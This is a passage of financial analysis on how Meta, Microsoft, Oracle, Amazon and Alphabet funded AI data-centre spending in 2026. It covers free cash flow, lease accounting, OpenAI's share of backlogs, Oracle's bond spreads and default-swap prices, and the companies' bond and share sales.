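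The better balance-sheet treatment depends on the contracts, especially any guarantee and how easily Meta can leave. The objection is stronger for free cash flow, because the vehicles postpone most of the cost even if outside investors do take the risk. A comparison with earlier years, when Meta paid for more of its construction directly, should count the vehicles' spending as Meta's. The same adjustment applies to other companies that use such vehicles, including Oracle.

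### Staff cuts and the remaining cash

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The Financial Times reported that executives had cut staff to free up resources for the investment programme.

The job cuts save little compared with Meta's capital spending. If each job cost $400,000 a year in cash, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's capex plan for 2026. Meta is also paying its remaining staff more. Share-based pay rose 58% in the second quarter, although headcount was 1% lower than a year earlier and still included most of the people who were leaving. Competition for AI researchers probably explains some of the increase.

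The job cuts cost money before they saved any. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance in the second quarter and probably paid much of it in the third, when most of the departing staff came off the headcount. Together with the legal settlement, severance could account for the whole $2.1 billion outflow that quarter, but only a small part of the $12.7 billion fall in free cash flow from a year earlier.

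Meta can afford such an outflow for now. It still held $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September. That was almost twice as much as a year earlier, but only because it had sold bonds and paused buybacks. Its long-term debt was about as large, at $83.7 billion at the end of June.

Meta's cash pile shrank by about $8 billion in the third quarter, nearly four times the free cash outflow. Most of the difference probably came from dividends and taxes on employees' share awards, which free cash flow leaves out and which cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If these payments continue and free cash flow stays between minus $10 billion and minus $20 billion a quarter, the $82 billion will last three to five quarters unless Meta raises more money.

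## Microsoft: the one of the four whose free cash flow stayed positive

Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they brought in. That was still 27% less than a year earlier, as 王 reported.

The table combines figures from OpenCapital's *Microsoft MSFT Q1 2026 earnings*, the cash flow statement in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, which summarizes the October call. Each figure for the last quarter of 2025 is a nine-month total minus the figures for the quarters before and after.

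| Quarter | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Cash paid for property and equipment, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Cash paid as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 45.1 | 19.4 | 25.7 | 43% |
| Q4 2025 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 5.9 | 84% |
| Q1 2026 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 66% |
| Q2 2026 | 55.4 | 35.8 | 19.6 | 65% |
| Q3 2026 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 68% |

In May, analysts expected Microsoft to burn cash in at least one quarter. It had not done so by the end of September, but it still could in the last quarter of the year.

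### More cash coming in

Microsoft's operating cash flow was the largest of the four and grew the fastest. Its capex, including new finance leases, grew the slowest, based on Fitzgerald's growth figures for the other three.

| Q3 2026 | Growth in operating cash flow | Growth in capex, with finance leases | Cash capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 118% | 179% |
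| Alphabet | −13% | 114% | 121% |
| Meta | 9% | 80% | 106% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 30% | 68% |

Microsoft's capex of $45.2 billion was 49% of its revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet and 54% at Meta. But its operating cash flow was 63% of revenue, while Meta's was 51% and Alphabet's 33%. Half of Microsoft's revenue was operating profit, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, credited strong cloud billings and collections for the growth in operating cash flow in the previous two quarters.

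Microsoft's capex grew slowly partly because the company started spending early. Its capex was already $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when Alphabet's was $24.0 billion. The 30% growth in capex is also a misleading explanation of free cash flow, because the cash Microsoft paid for equipment doubled over the same year, from $19.4 billion to $39.4 billion. The two growth rates differ so much because of leases.

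### Counting leases as purchases

Microsoft's announced capex includes new finance leases, but its free cash flow excludes them. The table shows the steps from announced capex to free cash flow, using figures from July, October and the April call (Microsoft).

| $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced capex | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Subtract new finance leases | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
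| Add the effect of paying earlier or later than delivery | 3.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Cash paid for property and equipment** | **30.9** | **35.8** | **39.4** |
| Reported free cash flow | 15.8 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| **Free cash flow with new finance leases treated as purchases** | **11.1** | **14.0** | **11.2** |

Treating the leases as purchases reduces Microsoft's free cash flow for the nine months by a third, but it stays positive in every quarter. The $11.2 billion in the third quarter was slightly more than the $10.2 billion that Microsoft returned to shareholders.

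The third row shows that over the nine months Microsoft paid $5.7 billion more for equipment than the value of the non-leased equipment it received. Amazon and Alphabet did the opposite, letting their unpaid equipment bills grow, so late payment does not explain why Microsoft did better.

Leases also change the comparison with 2025. Subtracting announced capex from operating cash flow gives free cash flow of $10.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $12.8 billion a year later, a rise of about 25%. The reported figure fell by 27% because Microsoft had leased more of its new capacity in 2025 and paid cash for more of it a year later.

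However, that improvement is partly an accounting effect. In July, Microsoft lengthened the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life usually counts as a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many new leases now count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of its capex.

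Microsoft expected the change to lower its announced capex for 2026 by about $15 billion, all from leases starting after June. If half of those leases began in the third quarter, treating them as purchases too would cut free cash flow to about $4 billion. The same buildings would have counted as capex in 2025, so the underlying trend in free cash flow was probably down.

The change will make Microsoft's reported free cash flow a stricter measure in later years, because it subtracts rent on operating leases but not principal repayments on finance leases.

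### Capacity rented from other firms

Microsoft also rents computing power from companies that buy AI chips and run them in their own data centres. As with a leased building, this moves the cost into later years.

At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, most of them for data centres, according to BTW Media. Alphabet's equivalent figure three months later was $130.5 billion. If Microsoft paid this evenly over 15 years, the payments would be about $22 billion a year, more than a third of its free cash flow for the twelve months to September. Some of these will be finance leases, and that part of the cost would not show up in Microsoft's own measure of free cash flow.

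### From $190 billion to $170 billion

Microsoft's spending plan for calendar year 2026 seemed to shrink twice, from about $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. Hood specified the calendar year for the first two figures on the calls, and Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026) reports that she did so again in October.

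The capex figure of about $170 billion is for calendar 2026, though some accounts leave the year unclear. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend over $50 billion in the last three, which adds up to about $170 billion. If the figure were for the fiscal year to June 2027, Microsoft would have only about $75 billion left for January to June, after spending at least $95 billion in the previous six months, yet it expected spending to accelerate in that half.

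The July cut came entirely from the lease reclassification, and Hood said that Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise unchanged. The October cut came from late deliveries of rented capacity, which Microsoft now expected in the first half of 2027. Microsoft had forecast third-quarter capex of more than $50 billion, about $5 billion above the actual figure (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*).

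The delay probably did little to raise free cash flow. Microsoft's capex excludes operating leases, so a delay in rented capacity could lower capex only if the contracts counted as finance leases. Finance leases do not affect reported free cash flow when they begin. Even if Microsoft had been due to pay the whole $5 billion in cash, its free cash flow would still have been $13.6 billion.

### Discipline or timing

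Recalculating the third quarter without Microsoft's advantages gives a rough comparison of the explanations. The first two rows after the reported figure use Meta's growth rates because Meta came closest to breaking even among the other three companies.

| Change to the third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None (as reported) | 18.6 |
| Operating cash flow grows 9%, as at Meta | 9.8 |
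| Capex grows 80%, as at Meta, and Microsoft pays the difference in cash | 1.0 |
| Microsoft pays for new finance leases in cash | 11.2 |
| It also pays in cash for the leases reclassified in July | About 4 |
| The late capacity arrives and Microsoft pays for it in cash | About 14 |

No single change would make free cash flow negative, but the first two together would lower it to about minus $8 billion. Growth in operating cash flow reflects a strong business more than restraint. The leases and late deliveries only postpone Microsoft's payments for that capacity.

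Microsoft's slower capex growth is the factor most likely to reflect spending discipline. On the October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that whenever Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft also got more out of the equipment it had. Its cloud business, Azure, beat forecasts in the third quarter of 2026 even though capacity arrived late, and Microsoft increased the computing throughput of its Copilot assistant by more than 50% in three months.

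But Hood was still telling analysts that demand exceeded supply. A company that cannot get all the capacity it wants will look restrained even if it isn't, and Microsoft had planned to spend much more in the second half of the year. In April its guidance implied about $118 billion of capex from July to December. By October that figure had fallen to $97 billion, and the reclassification and the delays explain nearly all of the difference.

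### More money for chips and servers

About 75% of Microsoft's third-quarter capex went on what it calls short-lived assets, mainly CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). The share had been about two thirds in the previous three quarters and, a year earlier, roughly half. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that the year-earlier spending on these assets included replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment.

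Short-lived spending rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion over the year, while long-lived spending fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The fall is probably another effect of the lease change. Adding back $7.5 billion of reclassified leases raises long-lived spending to about $19 billion and lowers the short-lived share to 64%. The rise in that share from a half to about two thirds therefore looks real, but the further rise to three quarters may only reflect the change in lease accounting.

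Hood explains the shift by saying that spending on chips and servers correlates with revenue. A building brings in nothing until Microsoft fills it with equipment, and customers were waiting for computing power. Microsoft had added 88 data centres in the year to June, so it had a lot of space to fill.

Higher prices for components, including memory and storage, also raised the share. Microsoft estimated in April that they would account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion in capex it then planned for 2026. If two thirds of the plan was for short-lived equipment and the whole $25 billion fell on that part, Microsoft was paying about 25% more for the same equipment. Hood argued in July that the increases affected everyone and that Microsoft could reflect them in the prices of new contracts. Raising new contract prices helps less with capacity Microsoft has already sold.

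The new mix makes the spending more expensive to sustain. If servers last six years and buildings 25, Microsoft has to spend an average of $10.30 a year on replacements for every $100 it divides equally between them. Putting $75 of that into servers raises the average by 31%, to $13.50. Buying $34 billion of chips and servers in one quarter means spending a similar amount to replace them around 2032, unless newer chips can do the same work for less.

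Short-lived equipment has an advantage if demand weakens. In July, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself against overbuilding. Hood replied that chips have relatively short lead times, so "you just slow down" the largest part of the spending. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year of a financial panic that followed a railway boom.

Hood's argument is convincing for chips Microsoft has not yet ordered. If Microsoft stopped expanding, its free cash flow could recover within a few quarters, much faster than if most of the money were going into half-finished buildings. But slowing down would not get back the money spent on chips already in place, and the $329.1 billion of signed leases would be much harder to get out of.

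### Azure's growth and OpenAI's share of the backlog

Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, the first for which Microsoft gave the figure in dollars. Analysts had expected $32.3 billion. Azure was growing faster than AWS, which was 39% larger. Microsoft expected Azure's growth to reach 49% to 50% in the next quarter.

Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The company expected about 30% of this, roughly $200 billion, to become revenue within twelve months.

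Most of the year's increase in the backlog came from OpenAI. The backlog was $392 billion in September 2025, just before OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, as BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* notes. That commitment equals 88% of the $285 billion increase since then. Between June and September 2026, the backlog fell by only $1 billion.

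Microsoft's June figures implied that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or 32%, of its backlog. The total had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, so it was about $368 billion in June 2025. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog had grown 25%. Even if OpenAI had accounted for none of it in 2025, other customers' contracts could have reached only $461 billion a year later, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI.

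The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI was already a major Azure customer. If OpenAI had accounted for $40 billion of the backlog in June 2025, its share a year later would have been 39%. According to Herrera, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033. That would be another 7% of the backlog if all of it is included.

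Microsoft's current cash flow depends much less on these companies. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than developers of leading AI models. If OpenAI failed to honour its contract, Microsoft's cash flow would suffer mainly in later years, when the company will be paying for the capacity it has bought and leased to serve OpenAI.

### The quarter to December

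The analysts who expected a quarter of negative free cash flow may have meant the last quarter of 2026. Microsoft's operating cash flow is usually lower at that time of year. It was about $22 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $36 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If it grows 29% again, it will be about $46 billion.

The $170 billion plan leaves about $52 billion of capex for the quarter. If leases and payment timing reduce this by as much as they did in the third quarter, Microsoft will pay about $46 billion in cash, and its free cash flow will be close to zero. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive for the whole fiscal year to June 2027, but a single quarter could still be negative.

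## Oracle: negative free cash flow funded from outside

Oracle's free cash flow turned negative about a year before Alphabet's and Meta's, and it has had to cover the shortfall with money from lenders, shareholders and its own customers. Microsoft paid for its data centres out of operating cash flow, and the other three hyperscalers each have a large older business that covers most of the cost. Oracle's older business, traditional software, is much smaller. It brought in $24.5 billion in the year to May 2026, 1% less than the year before.

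Oracle's fiscal 2026 ran from June 2025 to May 2026. The table combines Oracle's results with capex figures from SiliconANGLE (2026), Fortune and 凤凰网. Operating cash flow for fiscal 2025 is calculated from Oracle's growth rates.

| | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 | 102% |
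| Fiscal 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | 174% |
| June to August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 | 104% |
| June to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |
| Twelve months to August 2026 | 47.0 | 75.7 | −28.7 | 161% |

Oracle spent only 47% of its operating cash flow on capex in fiscal 2022, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*. Most of the later fall in free cash flow happened within three quarters, as the trailing-year total went from close to zero in May 2025 to minus $24.7 billion by February 2026.

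Amazon burned more cash than Oracle, but Oracle spends far more relative to its size. Its capex in the twelve months to August exceeded its revenue of about $72 billion.

### Cash that customers paid early

Oracle's free cash flow looks better in the latest quarter than in fiscal 2026 as a whole, but customers' prepayments probably explain much of the improvement. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of operating cash flow on $19.3 billion of revenue for the quarter. Operating cash flow is what remains after a company pays its staff and suppliers, so it normally can't exceed revenue unless customers pay in advance.

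Operating cash flow for the quarter was $15 billion higher than a year earlier, while profit was less than $2 billion higher. Depreciation for all of fiscal 2026 was $7.6 billion, so it can't have added more than a few billion dollars to the quarter's cash flow. That leaves perhaps $11 billion from prepayments and other working capital. Without that $11 billion, free cash flow would have been about minus $16 billion.

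Prepayments bring in cash on which Oracle pays no interest. But Oracle has to provide the computing later without being paid again, so prepayments raise free cash flow now and lower it in later years.

Oracle expects to spend up to $95 billion on capex in fiscal 2027 and to recover up to $25 billion of that from customers, according to The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*. In fiscal 2026, Oracle exceeded its $50 billion capex target by more than $5 billion.

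### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the contract would run for about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026. Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later.

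Oracle has to build most of the capacity before it can charge for it. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it and Oracle planned 4.5 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Together with the site the companies were already building in Abilene, Texas, the new data centres would exceed 5 gigawatts and use more than two million chips.

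Construction has sped up a lot. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to its AI customers between June and August 2026, 73% as much as in the whole previous year, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the September earnings call. At that pace, Oracle would need about 16 months to deliver 4.5 gigawatts to OpenAI, even if all the new capacity went to OpenAI.

Some sites could delay this. 凤凰网 cited a Bloomberg report that a gas pipeline for Oracle's New Mexico data centre was behind schedule, and Oracle was still applying for an air permit there. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, saw no sign that the site would miss the timetable behind the company's fiscal 2027 forecast. By November the Abilene site was nearly complete, and Oracle had all its permits for another large Texas site, in Shackelford County.

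The larger risk is that OpenAI can't pay. It accounted for over half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog in May 2026, according to Parameter, and it was still losing money. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would keep the data centres and chips it owned, but also its debts and leases.

If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle $60 billion a year, Oracle's loss would depend on what other customers paid for the capacity. If Oracle rented it all out again at a 30% discount, it would lose $18 billion of revenue a year, and its costs would hardly change. That is more than half of the $30 billion in free cash flow that Oracle is aiming for in fiscal 2029. A 50% discount or six months with the buildings empty would wipe out the whole amount, before any tax savings.

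Oracle has some evidence that it could find other customers. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said in September that customers had renewed or taken over every GPU contract expiring that quarter, at prices 20% above the old ones. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This suggests that chips stay useful for years, but Oracle had far fewer of them to rent out four years ago. It has never had to find new customers for several gigawatts of capacity at once, and a failure at OpenAI would probably come when other AI developers were also short of money.

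### Where the money comes from

In February 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling bonds and shares, Axios reported. In fiscal 2026 it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, about twice its free cash outflow. Oracle spent some of the excess on dividends, which cost about $6 billion a year at the current rate. It presumably used the remainder to repay older debt or kept it as cash.

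In June, Oracle said it would raise about another $40 billion in fiscal 2027. Half would come from selling new shares gradually at market prices, which it finished doing by the end of August. It also said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

On October 28, Oracle told investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing. Its shares closed 10.7% higher that day. On November 2, it filed to sell $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds, which together reached that limit. The shares closed that day 17.5% below their October 28 close, according to *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026). More than half of that fall came before the filing.

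Oracle raised $20 billion from new shares by August and another $20 billion in November, reaching the $40 billion total it had announced in June. The timing was unexpected, because Oracle sold bonds in a year when it had said it expected to sell no more. Raising the full amount so soon also left it no room under its own limit if costs rise.

That limit leaves out several other kinds of outside funding.

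| Source of funding | Amount | Effect on Oracle's free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other debt | $43 billion in fiscal 2026, $10 billion in November | None at first, then lower by the interest |
| New shares | $5 billion in fiscal 2026, $30 billion since | None |
| Chips that customers prepay for or supply | $75 billion of contracts by May 2026 | Prepayments raise it early; customers' own chips never become Oracle's capex |
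| Credit from suppliers | Unclear | Delays the cost and may keep some of it out altogether |
| Data centres leased from developers | $288 billion of leases that have not started | None during construction, then lower by at least part of the rent |

Oracle confirms that some customers supply their own chips. Most of the growth in its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from large AI contracts in which the customer either prepaid for the chips or bought and supplied them. Oracle signed another $30 billion of AI contracts in the following quarter and said they would not change its plans to raise capital. Prepayment and customer-supplied chips move much of the risk of owning chips to the customer, but they do little to reduce Oracle's risk on contracts it signed earlier on ordinary terms. The OpenAI contract predates the shift to these arrangements.

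Supplier credit, which Oracle calls vendor financing, could make its free cash flow look better than the underlying business. Repayments of a supplier's loan over several years usually count as financing, like finance lease repayments, so Oracle's formula would never subtract that part of the cost.

The leases are the largest item. Oracle, like Meta, has used special-purpose vehicles to keep data centres off its balance sheet. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) puts Oracle's leases that have not yet started at $288 billion. Spread evenly over 15 years, they would cost about $19 billion a year, or 41% of Oracle's operating cash flow in the twelve months to August.

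### What lenders charge

The clearest sign of lenders' growing doubts is the spread on Oracle's bonds, the extra yield they demand over US government bonds of similar maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Ehsan compares the November sale with Oracle's $25 billion bond sale in February.

| Bonds due in | Amount sold in November, $ billion | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread in February |
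|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.00 | 7.00% | 240 | 95 |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.45% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.85% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 (2036 in February) | 2.50 | 8.00% | 310 | 145 |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 8.65% | 335 | 170 |

The wider spreads add about $160 million a year to Oracle's interest costs on these $10 billion of bonds, which it can easily afford. But Oracle owed $125 billion at the end of August, and refinancing all of it at spreads 1.6 percentage points wider would eventually add $2 billion a year.

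The price of insurance against default also rose. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a company's bonds: the buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The table shows the premium in basis points for five years' cover.

| 2026 | Yearly premium |
|---|---|
| March 27 | 198 |
| Mid-July | 198 |
| November 25 | 356 |
| Around November 30 | 371 |
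| December 4 | 385 |

The first two figures are from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, the November 25 figure is from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and the last is from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. They come from more than one data provider, so small differences between them mean little, but the premium clearly almost doubled between July and December.

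At 385 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $385,000 a year. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the insurance seller would pay out 60% of the insured amount. The seller therefore breaks even if the yearly chance of default is roughly 3.85 ÷ 0.6, or 6.4%. That implies about a 28% chance of default over five years, compared with 15% at the July price. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk, and banks that have lent to Oracle's data-centre projects may be pushing up the price by buying cover to hedge their loans.

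The rating agencies were less worried. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one notch above junk (the grades for riskier borrowers), and said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend upfront on AI. In early November, Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one notch higher, at Baa2 and BBB, though Moody's outlook was negative. Fitch did not expect Oracle to raise much more capital.

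A downgrade to junk would hurt Oracle more than its last downgrade did. Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and 赵 reported in July that Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance. If more than one agency cut Oracle to junk, some of those funds would have to sell its bonds at a time when Oracle might need to refinance.

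### Oracle's forecast

In May, analysts had expected Oracle's free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2030, which starts in June 2029. At the company's investor day in October, Maxson forecast that it would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029 as capital spending declined, according to Dunya News' *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028* (2026).

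On November 20, Oracle also said that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that reports to the contrary were wrong. It was responding to doubts about its talks with suppliers, and it described those talks as additional options.

A rough calculation suggests the claim is plausible for fiscal 2027, but with little money to spare. Oracle expects to put at most $70 billion of its own cash into capex that year. If operating cash flow excluding prepayments is $35 billion to $45 billion, Oracle will be short by $31 billion to $41 billion after dividends. It has raised $40 billion. For the first half of fiscal 2028, it would have to rely on savings, supplier credit and rapid growth in cash flow. Even if it is "fully funded", it will still need the bond market to refinance old bonds.

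The forecast also depends on very fast growth. Oracle expects revenue of more than $225 billion in fiscal 2030, which means growing 35% a year for four years. Signed contracts support part of this. The company expects about half of its $664 billion backlog to become revenue within three years, an average of roughly $110 billion a year. But that depends on customers honoring their contracts, and OpenAI's contract alone would supply more than a quarter of the fiscal 2030 target.

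### How Oracle differs from the four

The accounts of Meta and Microsoft give a sense of how much less room Oracle has.

| | Oracle | One of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with yearly operating income | 4.7 times | Meta: 0.9 times |
| Capex as a share of revenue, latest quarter | 147% | Meta: 54% |
| Leases not yet started, in years of operating cash flow | 6.1 | Microsoft: 1.8 |
| OpenAI's share of the backlog | Over half | Microsoft: at least 32% |

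The debt ratios divide debt by the latest quarter's operating income, annualized, and Meta's excludes its legal charge. Including the November bonds raises Oracle's ratio to about 5. Ehsan puts Oracle's total debt higher, at $169 billion, perhaps because he includes leases. That figure would raise the ratio to 6.3.

Oracle also has less cash than its larger cloud rivals, so it would have to turn to investors again much sooner if its plans went wrong.

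Microsoft also has a large contract with OpenAI, but other customers provide most of its cloud revenue. Oracle lacks comparable revenue from other customers. On December 4, its shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

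## How the companies pay for the shortfall

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can raise money in more ways than Oracle and on much better terms. Their combined free cash flow was about negative $52 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while Microsoft's stayed positive. By the end of November, the three had arranged at least $248 billion of outside money, almost five times their shortfall.

The companies needed more money than the shortfall because free cash flow leaves out other large payments, such as acquisitions and dividends. They were also raising money early for 2027, when Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend considerably more.

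The bond figures in the table add Meta's latest dollar sale to a count that 中财网 published on November 30. The share figures combine the third-quarter sales that Rijo reported with figures from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

| 2026 | Buybacks | Bonds, $ billion | New shares, $ billion |
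|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Had little to cut | About 63 | None reported |
| Alphabet | None through September | About 45, probably in dollars only | 62.4 |
| Meta | Apparently none through September | About 40, plus a sale in euros | 37.5, of which 25 is due by November 2027 |
| Microsoft | Still returning cash to shareholders | Not in the published lists | None reported |

### Savings and buybacks

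Spending savings is the simplest option, since the company gives up only the interest it would have earned. The $143 billion Amazon held at the end of March would cover about a year of outflows at the third quarter's pace. But none of these companies wants to run its savings down to zero, because savings reassure suppliers and lenders.

Buybacks are optional, so a company short of cash usually stops them before anything else. Alphabet bought back no shares in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since its programme began in 2015, and none in the next two quarters. Meta spent $3.2 billion on buybacks in the third quarter of 2025 and nothing in the fourth. By the spring of 2026, the pause was its longest since 2017.

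Meta's pause seems to have continued in the third quarter of 2026, because its other payments account for nearly all of the fall in its savings that quarter. In October, Meta went further and began selling new shares.

Pausing buybacks saves Meta about $26 billion a year, but its free cash flow is on course to fall by $43 billion to $53 billion in 2026. Buybacks and dividends together used $31.6 billion in 2025, or 72% of its free cash flow. Now that Meta has stopped its buybacks, it can't cut them again and has to find any further money elsewhere.

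Amazon has never paid a dividend and has rarely bought back shares, so it had little to cut and sold bonds sooner. Microsoft still returns cash to shareholders and could cut some of those payouts if it needed to.

### Borrowing in more currencies

Before 2026 the hyperscalers seldom needed to borrow this much. The five largest sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026).

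Alphabet has borrowed in the widest range of markets. In May it sold €9 billion of bonds and its first yen bonds, worth ¥576.5 billion. In early August it sold $25 billion of dollar bonds. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company would now borrow in the US bond market twice a year. The August sale probably accounts for most of the $28.7 billion of notes Alphabet issued in the third quarter. On November 2 it began its second euro bond sale of the year.

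When Alphabet announced its share sale in June, it said it had borrowed more than $85 billion in six currencies over the previous year (Alphabet, 2026). Adding its third-quarter borrowing brings the total to about $114 billion in 16 months.

Meta raised $24.9 billion, after costs, from bonds in May. On November 3 it announced a $15 billion sale of dollar bonds in five parts, and the next day it opened its first sale of euro bonds, with maturities from four to 38 years, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026).

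By selling bonds in euros or yen, the companies can reach investors who buy few dollar bonds, instead of asking the same American funds for money every few months. It can also be cheaper. But Europe's market is much smaller. US technology companies had sold $39.3 billion of bonds in Europe by early November, compared with more than $250 billion in the United States, according to Reuters figures cited by 王. BNP Paribas expects American companies to sell €80 billion to €90 billion of euro bonds in 2027, mostly from hyperscalers.

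### Why the published totals disagree

*Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold about $194 billion of bonds that year by early August. Nearly four months later, 中财网's figures for the same companies added up to only $158 billion. The total sold can't fall during the year, so the two counts must cover different bonds. 中财网 left out the November sales by Meta and Oracle, and probably counted only dollar bonds.

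Estimates that include Microsoft differ at least as much. In early November, *Obligacje Big Tech. Ponad 370 mld USD i rekord w USA* (Ujazdowski, 2026) put the five companies' bonds at over $370 billion. Three weeks later, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same companies. EconoTimes also put all investment-grade bonds related to AI at about $368 billion, so Ujazdowski's figure may include other companies' bonds.

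| Total for 2026, $ billion | What it covers | Counted up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, probably in dollars only | November 30, without that month's sales by Meta and Oracle | 中财网 |
| About 194 | The same four companies, probably in all currencies | August 7 | Prior |
| Almost 220 | Hyperscalers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Mid-August | 金融界 |
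| 228–296 | The four hyperscalers and Oracle | Late November | EconoTimes |
| Over 250 | US technology companies' bonds in the US | Early November | 王 |
| Over 370 | The four and Oracle, on an unclear basis | Early November | Ujazdowski |
| 599 | AI-related debt of all kinds of companies | Late November | EconoTimes |
| Over 680 | A Federal Reserve measure of debt for advanced computing | October | EconoTimes |

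The last two totals include developers, chipmakers and other borrowers besides the five hyperscalers, so they are a poor guide to how the five cover their own shortfall. The Federal Reserve's measure also includes some privately sold securities and leaves out others. The most plausible range for the five companies is $228 billion to $296 billion, about twice what they borrowed in 2025.

### Alphabet's share sales

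Alphabet announced in June that it would sell $80 billion of shares, one of the largest equity deals ever, and strong demand took the total to $90 billion.

| Part of the plan | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 20.7 |
| Convertible preferred shares | 19.3 |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 |
| Shares to sell gradually at market prices | 40.0 |
| **Total** | **90.0** |

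The preferred shares pay a dividend for about three years and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029. The number of ordinary shares each holder receives depends on the share price at the time. Alphabet spent part of the proceeds on options that limit the dilution.

The $12.4 billion Alphabet raised in the third quarter almost certainly came from the gradual sales, because the other parts closed in June. Most of it was probably to cover tax on employees' shares, which has little to do with data centres. Employees owe income tax when they receive shares, so Alphabet holds back some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. It now plans to sell new shares to cover that cash, and expects this to take about $30 billion of the $40 billion.

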